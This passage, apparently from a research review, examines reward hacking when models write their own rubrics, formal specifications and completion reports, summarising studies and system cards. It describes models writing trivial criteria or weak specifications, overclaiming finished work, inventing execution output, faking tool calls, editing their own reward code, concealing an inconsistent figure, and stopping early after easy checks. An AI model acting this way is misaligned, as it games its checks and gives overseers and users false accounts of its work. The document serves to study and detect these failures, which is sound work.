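Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a user asks for advice on writing an essay and wants the answer in English, in all capitals and in no more than 30 words. A rubric might give a weight of 2 to each of these three requirements and 1 to the usefulness of the advice. A useful 25-word answer in English with normal capitalization would fail only the capitals criterion and score 5/7, or 0.71.

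In these experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, rather than the policy, wrote the rubrics from reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues used them to train a 7-billion-parameter model. They also compared several sources of rubrics on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. The trained model scored 35.9% with rubrics written using a reference answer, 32.0% with rubrics written without one, and 34.8% with the physicians' own rubrics. It scored 23.9% when trained on marks given without a rubric or a reference answer. A model can therefore write a useful rubric from the task alone, but it writes a better one with a reference answer.

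A rubric can also mislead even when the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trained model that strong judges rated above its starting version when they used the rubric. Similar judges preferred the starting version when they compared the answers without a rubric. The trained model had met the rubric's criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out, such as precision and brevity.

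### A rubric written before the answer

In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write its own rubric and then an answer to satisfy it. The tasks were instructions with several requirements, like the essay request above. Each task also came with a "golden" rubric from a public dataset, OpenRubrics. Language models had generated these rubrics too, but the model being trained had no control over them.

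The reward for an attempt had three parts:

R = 0.3 × golden-rubric score + 0.5 × own-rubric score + 0.2 × format score.

A separate model that the researchers had trained beforehand decided whether the answer met each criterion in either rubric. Explicit requirements counted twice as much as general principles. Nobody scored the quality of the policy's rubric directly.

Yu and colleagues recognised that the policy could raise its own-rubric score by writing a few trivial criteria, and they designed the format score to prevent this. For a rubric with n criteria, it is

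max(0, 1 − |n − 10|/5),

provided that software can separate the rubric from the answer. The score is 1 for ten criteria and falls to 0 at five or fifteen. Nearly all the golden rubrics had between five and fifteen criteria, and ten was the most common number.

The table shows the formula's results for one answer, which scores 0.7 on the golden rubric, paired with each of three rubrics the policy might have written.

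| Policy's rubric | Golden part | Own-rubric part | Format part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten demanding criteria, 60% met | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Three trivial criteria, all met | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Ten trivial criteria, all met | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.91 |

The format score cancels the advantage of writing three trivial criteria, but it doesn't stop a model from writing ten trivial ones. The formula alone would also accept one criterion written ten times, much as the agent in the DeepMind experiment ended up filling its quota of tests by repeating the same test.

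### Better answers from worse rubrics

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the policy to imitate about 5,000 rubrics and answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then trained copies of it with different combinations of the rewards. The table gives three results for each copy. The first is its average score on three instruction-following benchmarks. The second, a measure of rubric quality, is how often a separate judge using the policy's rubrics picks the better answer on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges. The third is the policy's average score under its own rubrics on two of the instruction-following benchmarks.

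| Training | Instruction following | Rubric quality | Own-rubric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.22 | 71.74 | 58.91 and 60.15 |
| Then golden rubrics only | 56.81 | 74.55 | 68.70 and 75.12 |
| Then own rubrics only | 57.17 | 68.13 | 69.00 and 75.45 |
| Then both | 57.88 | 73.63 | 69.38 and 77.82 |

When trained with only its own rubrics, the policy followed instructions better than before, and about as well as when trained with the golden rubrics. But its rubrics became worse at guiding a judge, scoring below the original model's 71.26. Training with the golden rubrics improved both the answers and the rubrics.

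A rubric can help the model that wrote it even if it is not a good measure of others' work. In the essay example above, a model that reasoned freely before answering identified the requirements but ignored the one about capital letters and wrongly concluded that it had met them all. The model trained to write a rubric listed the requirements and met them all in 16 words. Writing a rubric first also seems to help in general. A model that reasoned freely and was trained on the golden rubrics averaged 54.01, almost three points less than the model that wrote rubrics and was trained on the same reward.

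Yu and colleagues attribute the gains from self-written rubrics to greater consistency between the rubric and the answer. The last column only weakly supports this, because training on the golden rubrics alone raised the policy's score on its own rubrics almost as much. That score is also ambiguous, because it can rise when the answers improve or when the criteria get easier.

The fall in rubric quality also does not prove that the criteria became trivial. The decline came from questions about factual accuracy, focus and safety, while the score for precise instruction following barely changed, from 56.88 to 57.50. The policy may instead have lost skill at writing criteria for subjects that its training tasks did not cover. Counting how many bad answers each rubric accepts on the training tasks would distinguish the two explanations.

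Several features of the experiment probably kept the rubrics usable. The policy began with rubrics copied from a stronger model. Its answers met only about 60% of its criteria, so it could earn much more by improving the answers. The format score discouraged very short lists. The tasks spelled out many of their requirements, so a policy could write a reasonable rubric mostly by restating the request. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not carry over to creative writing or long conversations, where criteria are harder to define.

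Training was also short, with the best results after about 90 steps, far fewer than it took for the tests in the DeepMind experiment to become trivial. Steps in the two experiments are not equivalent, but there is reason to expect trouble in a longer run, because once the answers stop improving, the policy can still raise its own-rubric score by writing easier criteria. The golden rubrics would discourage this only indirectly, since they score the answer and not the policy's rubric. A designer who kept them for monitoring could watch for an own-rubric score that rises while the golden-rubric score stays flat.

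*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes another form of monitoring, in which a stronger judge from a different model family regrades the policy's answers to new tasks every 20 steps. This would reveal answers that fool the training judge, but not a trivial rubric if the stronger judge used the same rubric, because the answers really would satisfy it.

### One rubric for a whole group of answers

In Think-with-Rubrics, every attempt contains its own rubric. The training algorithm compares attempts at the same task, so an attempt with easy criteria can score above the others even if its answer is no better. In *EvoRubric*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) also had the policy write rubrics for its own work, but scored a whole group of answers against the same criteria. An easy criterion then gives every answer the same credit, which the algorithm removes when it subtracts the group's average.

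The policy first writes eight answers to a question. In a second role, it reads them and writes four sets of new criteria, which supplement a fixed basic rubric. A frozen copy of the original policy rejects criteria that are factually wrong, unsupported or redundant, and a larger frozen model grades the answers. In its rubric-writing role, the policy earns more for criteria that

- pass the validity check;
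- separate the eight answers, so that some meet the criterion and others don't;
- rank the answers in much the same order as the other three sets do.

Software stores the best new criteria for the next time the question comes up and removes a criterion once every answer satisfies it, so the rubric can become more demanding as the policy improves.

Guan and colleagues used EvoRubric to train 8-billion-parameter models for medicine, writing and science. The average score on five benchmarks was 56.28, compared with 53.19 when an untrained model of the same size wrote new criteria and 52.90 with fixed rubrics. In a blind comparison on 50 medical questions, human annotators preferred EvoRubric's answer in 42% of cases and the answer from the version with the untrained rubric writer in 28%.

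Human annotators found that 39.06% of the stored criteria for 20 medical questions were invalid without the validity check, compared with 5.10% with it. Without the check, the model's score on one medical benchmark also fell to 47.81, below the 49.25 it had before training. Criteria can separate answers for bad reasons, so it isn't enough that they separate them. The four sets can agree and still share an error, because one model wrote them all and the frozen checker started from the same model.

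The share of stored criteria that were valid and distinct and added something to the basic rubric also fell, from 89.19% after the first pass through the training data to 75.16% after the fourth.

### Should the author see the answers first?

Reading the answers helps a model writing a rubric find faults it would not have predicted. However, a model that looks for differences between answers may overlook a requirement that all of them meet or all of them miss. Liu and Wang (2026) make this objection in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* and train a separate 4-billion-parameter model to write rubrics from the instruction alone. Its criteria matched those of human experts more closely than the criteria from two models trained on rubrics made by comparing good and bad answers did.

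They then trained the rubric writer further, rewarding it when its rubric scored the answer people preferred above the one they rejected. Average accuracy at picking the preferred answer rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following tasks a measure of agreement with expert rubrics fell from 46.3 to 38.1. The rubrics replaced explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with generic qualities such as accuracy. As in Think-with-Rubrics, the reward made the rubrics better for one use but worse by another measure, even though the rubric writer was not the policy being scored.

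Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, let the author see answers but try to remove the criteria that this can produce. The author is an outside language model, GPT-5.1 in the main experiments, and needs no training. The method compares five answers from a strong model with three from a weak one and calculates each criterion's *strong–weak edge*:

e = share of strong answers that meet it − share of weak answers that meet it.

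If four of the five strong answers and one of the three weak answers meet a criterion, its edge e is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The software removes criteria with an edge below −0.10, which weak answers meet more often than strong ones. This rule would keep a trivial criterion that every answer meets, because its edge is 0. A language model therefore also checks for criteria that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy, and the software removes those.

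Before this pruning, the author writes deliberately poor answers that the rubric might accept. A reviewer that sees only the task and one of these answers lists the answer's defects, and the author adds criteria for any that the rubric missed. Zhou and colleagues similarly required failure cases for checking functions. Adding these criteria raised the average correlation with rankings based on expert rubrics from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest improvement of any single stage. After two rounds of additions and pruning, the correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. Even 0.428 is only a moderate correlation, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts review the results.

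EvoRubric and Rubricon use different evidence to remove criteria that are too easy to satisfy. EvoRubric retires a criterion when all the current policy's answers satisfy it, so it can adapt as the policy changes but misses any fault those answers don't reveal. Rubricon tests for such faults using answers written to expose them, but it finishes the rubric before training begins.

### Attacking rubrics on impossible tasks

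*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily an answer can exploit a generated rubric. Each task gives a small set of documents and asks for a conclusion they cannot support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Eleven language models wrote rubrics from the question and documents alone. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer meant to score as high as possible, and a smaller model graded that answer and an honest one. The researchers counted a rubric as exploited if the attacking answer scored at least as high as the honest one and Opus 5, in a separate role, found that the attacking answer broke a prepared list of rules for honest answers.

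One task required the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, using documents that contained no trials of prevention. A rubric written by one of Anthropic's Sonnet models treated this lack of evidence as evidence of no effect, giving full marks on one criterion for answering 0.0% on the grounds that no trials existed. An answer written to exploit the rubric gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

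Across 150 tasks, the attacker exploited 8% to 26% of the rubrics, depending on the model that wrote them. On 45 tasks that the researchers had selected because rubrics from at least two of three reference models had failed, the range was 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the prepared rules failed on none of the 45, so sound rubrics were possible for these tasks. Asking three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their rates on these tasks from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36%, and from 67% to 49%, although only the last reduction was clearly larger than chance might explain.

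The exploitation rate also depends heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. With the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33.3% with Opus 5 as the judge, 66.7% with a Gemini model and 75.6% with a GPT model. Qin and colleagues do not claim to know which judge is most accurate.

The rubric writers in this test gained nothing from a successful attack, so their rubrics were exploitable without any training pressure. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 tasks, and on 27 tasks the attacker exploited some but not all of the six. Some of this variation comes from the attacker and judges, but if the rest comes from the rubrics, a policy that scored its own work would already be writing both sound and exploitable rubrics, and training could reinforce either kind.

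## Formal specifications written by the model that must satisfy them

A language model that grades an answer against a rubric can make mistakes, which formal verification avoids by using a proof checker. In *verified code generation*, a model writes the formal specification, the program, and the proof that the program meets the specification. In *VERINA* (2025), Ye, Yan and colleagues give the example of a program that removes one element from an array. Its specification has a *precondition*, which defines the inputs the program must handle, and a *postcondition*, which defines the acceptable outputs. The precondition requires the position of the element to lie within the array. The postcondition requires the new array to be one element shorter, with earlier elements unchanged and later ones moved one place to the left.

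In the proof language Lean, the model writes the proof step by step. In Dafny and Verus (which verifies Rust programs), an automatic solver does most of the proving and the model adds hints.

A proof covers every allowed input, whereas tests cover only a few. But here the model wrote the specification, and even a flawless proof guarantees only what the specification requires, as with the median specification that accepted the mean.

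### What a specification for sorting can leave out

*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses sorting to illustrate the problem. Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The checker would correctly accept a proof that this program meets the specification.

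Some obvious repairs also fall short. The table shows which specifications accept each of four outputs for the input [3, 1, 3].

| Output | In order | In order, same length | In order, same length, same set of values | In order, a rearrangement of the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [] | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| [0, 0, 0] | accept | accept | reject | reject |
| [1, 1, 3] | accept | accept | accept | reject |
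| [1, 3, 3] | accept | accept | accept | accept |

A rearrangement must contain each number as many times as the input does. If the specification requires this as well as correct order, there is exactly one acceptable output for any list of numbers. Proving that a program meets both requirements takes more work than proving only that its output is in order. A program that returns an empty list meets the order requirement with almost no proof, while a sorting program that must meet both needs an argument that no step loses or duplicates a number. A reward for verification alone would therefore favour the weaker specification, which requires only order.

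### Soundness and completeness

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, define two ways in which a specification should match an informal request. Let R_I be the set of input-output pairs that the request allows, and R_F the set that the formal specification allows. The specification is

- *sound* if R_F ⊆ R_I, so that it accepts nothing the request rules out;
- *complete* if R_I ⊆ R_F, so that it accepts everything the request allows.

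A specification is faithful if it is both sound and complete. A weak specification is unsound. For example, one that requires only an ordered output accepts [] for [3, 1, 3]. It is still complete, because it accepts every correctly sorted list. A specification that requires a strictly increasing rearrangement of the input is sound but incomplete. It rejects [1, 3, 3], the correct output for [3, 1, 3], and no program can satisfy it for a list with repeated numbers.

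A model can also make verification easier by narrowing the precondition. If the precondition allows only lists that are already in order, a program that returns its input unchanged meets both sorting requirements. Such a specification violates completeness because it leaves out inputs that the request covers. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program passes verification.

### How often models write faithful specifications

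Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write preconditions and postconditions in Verus for 581 Codeforces problems, then compiled each specification into code that accepts or rejects concrete examples. The examples came from the site's official tests and from "hacks", inputs that competitors design to break each other's programs. A successful hack makes a program produce a wrong output, which a sound specification must reject. The models could check their drafts against three correct examples but saw no examples that the specifications should reject.

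| Model | Accepted every example it should | Also rejected every example it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Three open models | 24.8% to 31.8% | 21.5% to 25.5% |

The difference between the columns is the share of specifications that looked complete but accepted an invalid input or a wrong output. For GPT-5.3-Codex, this was about a quarter of the specifications that passed the first check. The model could often solve the same problems in ordinary code. Among problems where its specification was wrong and each input had only one correct output, the researchers had Python attempts for 187, and 153 of them succeeded. The model was also unreliable at judging its own specifications, approving 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

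This benchmark did not reward models for weak specifications, so the errors show what models write before any training pressure towards weakness. Finite tests can miss faults, so the true rates of faithful specifications may be lower than measured.

### Writing the specification, then the program

In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation*, Qian, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested models on 400 tasks in C, Java, Rust and Python. Given a request and a function signature, a model wrote a specification and then had to write a program that verified against it. The researchers had prepared a hidden list of obligations for each task, and an automatic procedure checked whether the specification covered them all.

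The table shows averages over four models and four languages, calculated from the published counts. In the second row, the model also repairs the program using the verifier's error messages. In the third, the model lists the constraints in the request before it writes the specification, then reviews the result.

| Method | Program verified | Verified, all obligations covered | Verified, coverage incomplete |
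|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 71% | 44% | 27% |
| With program repair | 80% | 47% | 33% |
| With a more careful specification | 66% | 46% | 20% |
| With both | 76% | 49% | 27% |

With the direct method, more than a third of the verified programs met a specification that did not fully cover the request. Repair raised the share of programs that were verified by nine percentage points, but raised the share verified against a specification that covered every obligation by only three. The specification stayed fixed during repair, so changing the program could not restore an obligation that the specification omitted.

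More careful specifications covered more of the request but made verification less likely. For Kimi-K2.7-Code on the Rust tasks, average coverage rose from 70% to 76%, while the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100. Qian and colleagues suggest that the new specifications required harder proofs, though some may also have been needlessly complex or too strict. A reward based only on verification would have been lower for the more careful specifications.

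However, the models did not generally make the task easy for themselves. They produced verified programs in over 86% of cases when the researchers supplied the specifications, compared with 71% when the models wrote their own. The models had not been trained on these results, so they could not have learned from them that easier specifications bring more reward.

### Specifications written from faulty code

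A model that sees the program first can copy its faults into the specification, so the faulty program can then pass verification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 903 faulty C programs written by human competitors. They gave three models the request and the program, without mentioning that the program was wrong, and the models wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C. Since every program was faulty, a faithful specification should have made verification fail.

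| Model | Faithful | Passed because it followed the faulty code | Passed because it was weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 222 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 219 | 36 | 33 |

About a quarter of the attempts were faithful. Most of the rest had syntax errors, contradicted the request or were too complex to classify. False passes were much rarer, and for each model more of them came from following the code than from weak criteria.

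That comparison is tentative. The labels came from an automatic procedure that agreed only moderately with human reviewers. The study also had no control in which the models wrote specifications for the same tasks without the faulty code, so some of the errors in the middle column may be misreadings of the request that the models would have made anyway.

Fewer specifications verify when the model can't see the code. On 500 correct programs, 23% of specifications verified when the models saw only the code, 18% when they saw the code and the request, and 9% when they saw the request and the function signature. In one task, the request defined a growing rhombus of cells step by step, and the program counted the cells with the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it used the same formula as its postcondition, which verified at once. When it also saw the request, it wrote out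 the step-by-step definition, and the verifier could not prove that the formula matched. The first specification was correct only because the program was, and a wrong formula copied from the code would have been just as easy to verify.

### Filtering out trivial specifications

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, described an early defence. They used Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to translate verified Dafny programs into Verus. Successful translations became examples in the prompts for later rounds, so one trivial specification could encourage others. The researchers used three filters to prevent this:

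- Fixed rules rejected commands that let anything verify. For example, `assume(false)` has the verifier accept a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows.
- A comparison model rejected translations whose specification or algorithm did not match the Dafny original.
- An "exploit" model looked for a trivial program that met the specification, such as one that returns an empty array. If the trivial program verified, the researchers discarded the translation.

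The comparison needs a trusted original, which isn't available when a model starts from an English request. The exploit model needs no original, but it can only reject specifications for which it finds a trivial solution. It would probably catch the sorting specification that requires only order, but it might miss the one that accepts [1, 1, 3], because a program has to do some real computation to satisfy it.

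People wrote the specifications used in the final evaluation of AlphaVerus. The model produced verified solutions to 33% of the problems in a version of HumanEval adapted for Verus.

### Proving that a specification is weak

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) defines weakness in a way that software can check. A specification is *strong* if it allows exactly one output for every input that meets its precondition, and *weak* if it allows more than one for some such input.

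To prove that a specification is weak, the tool finds two programs that both verify against it but return different outputs for the same valid input, which means A(x) contains at least two outputs. In one example, a program had to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step was too long, but its specification only required the result to be zero or more. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returned 462, but a program that always returned 0 also verified.

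The tool first tries to prove that the specification is strong, meaning that it allows only one result for each input. It calls the program twice on the same input and has Dafny try to prove that the results are equal, using only the specification and not the program's code. If the proof fails, the tool makes small changes to the program, as in mutation testing, and keeps the altered versions that still verify. It then runs them and the original on up to 200 valid inputs. When two programs give different outputs for the same input, the tool saves both programs and the input as a certificate, which a separate validator checks with Dafny.

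The researchers applied this to 3,910 specifications from two collections. The tool automatically proved 3,055 specifications weak and 515 strong. For the remaining 340, the researchers and an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 completed the certificates, and the validator accepted them all. In total, 3,323 specifications were weak and 587 were strong. The larger collection included a category that was weak by design, so these totals don't show how common weak specifications are in general.

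The certificates also exposed errors in the collections' own labels. In the larger collection, the labels recorded whether a language model had been told to write strong or weak specifications, and 252 of the 359 single-program files labelled strong had weak ones. People labelled the smaller collection, and 19 of the 185 specifications they considered strong were weak. Experts have made similar mistakes in real systems. The specification of IronFleet, a verified distributed system, did not require the system to process each request exactly once. Other researchers disabled the code that removed duplicate requests, and the system still verified.

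The automatic search for certificates missed 268 weak specifications, so a specification without a certificate may still be weak. In 107 cases the search found no input that met the precondition, and in 145 it found valid inputs but no difference in the outputs. In the other 16, it could not generate inputs or altered programs.

### When a strong specification is the wrong one

A specification can allow exactly one output and still require the wrong one. If a user wants the median to be the average of the two middle numbers but the specification defines it as the lower one, the specification is strong and a faulty program can satisfy it. A postcondition that copies a wrong formula from the code has the same problem. Silva and colleagues found one specification in the human-labelled collection that allowed only one result, which differed from the one in the task description. A narrow precondition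 can also go unnoticed, because the definition of a strong specification considers only the inputs that the precondition allows.

Conversely, a weak specification can be faithful to the request. If the request is to return the position of any 20 in a list, a correct specification accepts more than one answer when the list contains more than one 20.

A strong specification may still not match the request, so the two have to be compared. In claimcheck, one model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of an array, but the specification required the output to match the array without its last element. That specification is strong, so DafnyCert would not flag it, but the translation made the mismatch obvious.

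Amster and colleagues tested the method on 362 pairs of requests and Dafny specifications. In 182 pairs, the specification did not match the request, yet every program verified. The method caught 94.5% of these mismatches and accepted 91.7% of the faithful specifications, an average of 93.1%. A single model given both texts and the same guidance averaged 88.9%. With the strongest judge, the advantage over a single model almost disappeared when the judge also saw the specification. The mismatches came from deliberate edits to correct examples, so the test did not include specifications from a model trained to get past the judge.

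## Progress reports and claims of completion in long tasks

A proof checker's verdict does not depend on how the agent describes its work. In a task that lasts many hours, though, a judge may have little evidence beyond what the agent wrote, such as a summary, a ticked task list or a log. The session also often ends when the agent says the job is done, so the agent decides when to stop as well as how to describe the result.

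*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analyses 20,574 coding sessions, describes a typical case. A developer asked an agent to check again whether a task was complete and working. The agent replied that it had reviewed everything and that 10 out of 10 items were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

### How a report becomes a reward

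Let z be the agent's report. If the judge J reads only the task and the report, the reward is

R = J(x, z),

and the work y affects it only through what the agent writes about it. Suppose an agent has finished seven of ten items. An honest report earns 0.7, and a claim to have finished all ten earns 1 if the judge believes it and 0 if the judge finds out. If the judge finds out with probability d, the false claim earns 1 − d on average, so it pays whenever d is below 0.3. For an agent that has finished only two items, it pays whenever d is below 0.8. The less the agent has done, the more checking it takes to make honesty the better policy.

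A selective report is harder to penalise because an agent that describes only its seven finished items has written nothing false. The table shows where a false or selective statement can raise the score, and what a judge would need to detect it.

| What the judge reads | Statement that pays | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | "I reviewed every file", when the agent skipped some | A record of the files it opened |
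| Task list | A tick beside an unfinished item | Trying the feature |
| Test results | A real pass, but for an older version | The version that the tests ran on |
| Log written by the agent | Invented command output | A log that the agent cannot edit |

Judges sometimes reward such statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model learning to predict the output of an agent's tools began adding assurances of success to its predictions. These assurances raised the judge's scores without making the predictions more accurate. But in another experiment the paper cites, a fixed persuasive reply containing no information about the task won fewer than 1% of comparisons with a real model's answers.

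In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in a series of environments that it could game, starting with flattery. In a later environment, the model could earn reward by editing a checklist to mark unfinished tasks as complete. Training on the earlier environments made the model more likely to do this. After training on the whole series, the model edited the code that computed its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, although nobody had trained it to do so.

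The researchers had built these environments to be easy to game. More recently, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that reward hacking learned in realistic production coding environments also led to broader misbehaviour (cited in Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*). Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

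### How often reports are wrong

Yang and colleagues compared 435 reports from real coding sessions with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of the reports. They did not count a claim as unsupported just because there was no test for it.

They also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real progress. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had pushed the result to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for. In another, an agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old version. Users had noticed the problem in all of these cases, so less visible errors may be under-represented. Users sent an average of 4.3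 further messages to deal with each challenged claim.

Smyth and colleagues built a more controlled test, OverclaimBench, in which agents had to review every file in a collection. The collections were small enough to fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, agents covered every file in only 32.1% of 1,140 runs. In the other runs, the reports fell into three groups:

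- 52.8% explicitly claimed a complete review;
- 27.5% did not mention the gap;
- 19.6% admitted it.

Models differed in how they misled the reader. When its review was incomplete, Claude Opus 5 falsely claimed full coverage 59% of the time but never simply omitted the gap. Grok 4.6 made the false claim 9.8% of the time and omitted the gap 65.9% of the time. A judge that penalised only false statements would therefore miss most of Grok's misleading reports.

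The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but they had warned the user. These rates come from five scenarios designed to require thorough reading, so they do not apply to agent work in general.

Developers' own figures can be much lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a classifier that flagged training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. It flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6 in environments that both models shared. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so it will miss others.

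*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) also found little false reporting of one kind. Each of its small coding tasks contained a shortcut that only looked like a solution. Most of the 14 agent configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because they count different things.

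| Source | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A real report with at least one false or unsupported claim | 37% of reports |
| Smyth and colleagues | An incomplete review with a false claim or an undisclosed gap | 80% of incomplete reviews |
| *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* | Taking a planted shortcut and reporting success | None in 12 runs for most configurations |
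| Anthropic | A training episode whose report clearly contradicts the work | 0.16% to 0.59% of episodes, depending on the model |

Yang and colleagues' counts imply that a report from a real session contains about six checkable claims, and a report with even one error counts in the first row. Smyth and colleagues' percentage excludes every run in which the agent completed the whole task. Different tests can also give different results for the same model. Anthropic's classifier flagged 0.46% of training episodes for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a commentary by a consulting firm, quotes a 65.2% rate of dishonest code summaries for that model from an earlier Anthropic system card.

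Fewer figures exist for the narrower category of claims about tests that the agent never ran. *AgentSWE* (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents. Records contradicted six of the builders' final reports, and in four of these the builder vouched for code that it had never run in its final form. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a review of about 1.5 million training episodes found invented execution output and programs that the model had submitted without running. In one case the model wrote "Check sample 1 quickly mentally: trust" in its private reasoning and then submitted its program. Anthropic gives these as examples, without rates. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

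In real sessions, the evidence against a false claim is often in the log, but a judge catches more false claims when told what to look for. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and the logs of the preceding work. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it found 59.71% of them. With instructions based on their classification of common errors, it found 86.98% and raised fewer false alarms.

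### Mistakes, incentives and deception

Comparing an agent's report with its log can show that the report is false, but not why. The agent may have made an honest mistake, training may have rewarded it for sounding successful, or it may have known the truth and concealed it.

Some errors look like carelessness. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent added four items to a list of six and reported a total of 14, with nothing obvious to gain from the error. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. The same report left out four declines in performance that the agent had recorded, which did make its work look better.

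The errors tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed completion. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. If the errors came from unbiased carelessness, there would probably have been a few false admissions as well.

We would expect reports to lean towards success if training rewarded convincing reports, but the lean doesn't prove that it did. Smyth and colleagues suggest another possibility. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, the reward never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. A model could then learn to claim completion without any false claim ever having earned reward. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Researchers would have to train copies of one model with different rewards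 for reporting and compare the results.

The most direct evidence about incentives comes from OpenAI, which, according to Smyth and colleagues, attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench. There was no comparison model without this training, so that figure doesn't show how much the training helped.

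Evidence of deliberate deception has to show that the model recognized its claim was false. Anthropic found such a case while monitoring Claude Opus 5. The model calculated 3,300 as the answer to an accounting question, but that was not one of the options. In its private reasoning, it decided to leave out a figure that would have exposed the inconsistency, and it then presented 3,600 as the calculated result. Anthropic saw cases at least this serious in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. A model may not write down everything that affects its answer, so a false claim can be deliberate even when the written reasoning shows no sign of it.

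Logs are not always reliable either. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the research organisation METR into the July 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. A judge therefore needs a log recorded by software outside the agent's control.

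### Stopping at an easy check

An agent can also stop too early without making a false statement. In *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, Fu describes seeing this while training large coding agents. The agent reasoned about which tests the evaluation would probably run, wrote a couple of easy ones and declared the task done as soon as they passed. It did not tamper with anything, so monitoring for cheating did not catch this behavior.

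A reward based on the agent's own check would encourage it to declare the task complete too early. Suppose a program has passed an easy check but has only a 60% chance of being correct. Another hour of work would raise the chance to 80%, but there is a 5% risk that the agent runs out of time and submits nothing. The table shows the expected reward for each choice.

| Reward depends on | Stop now | Work another hour |
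|---|---|---|
| The agent's own easy check | 1 | 0.95 |
| Held-out tests | 0.60 | 0.76 |

Fu's account is one developer's observation, and the published evidence supports only parts of it. Fu cites the DeepMind experiment on self-written tests as an example, but the model there always wrote one set of tests and one program, so it never had to decide when to stop. The Opus 5 system card does list attempts to satisfy inferred grading criteria instead of doing the requested task, but again gives no rate.

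Anthropic measured how often Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader during training when the prompt had not described one. It did so in most of the longer agentic coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning, and the rate stayed fairly constant. Anthropic does not think the model was gaming the grader in most of these cases. These figures don't show that thinking about a grader makes agents stop early.

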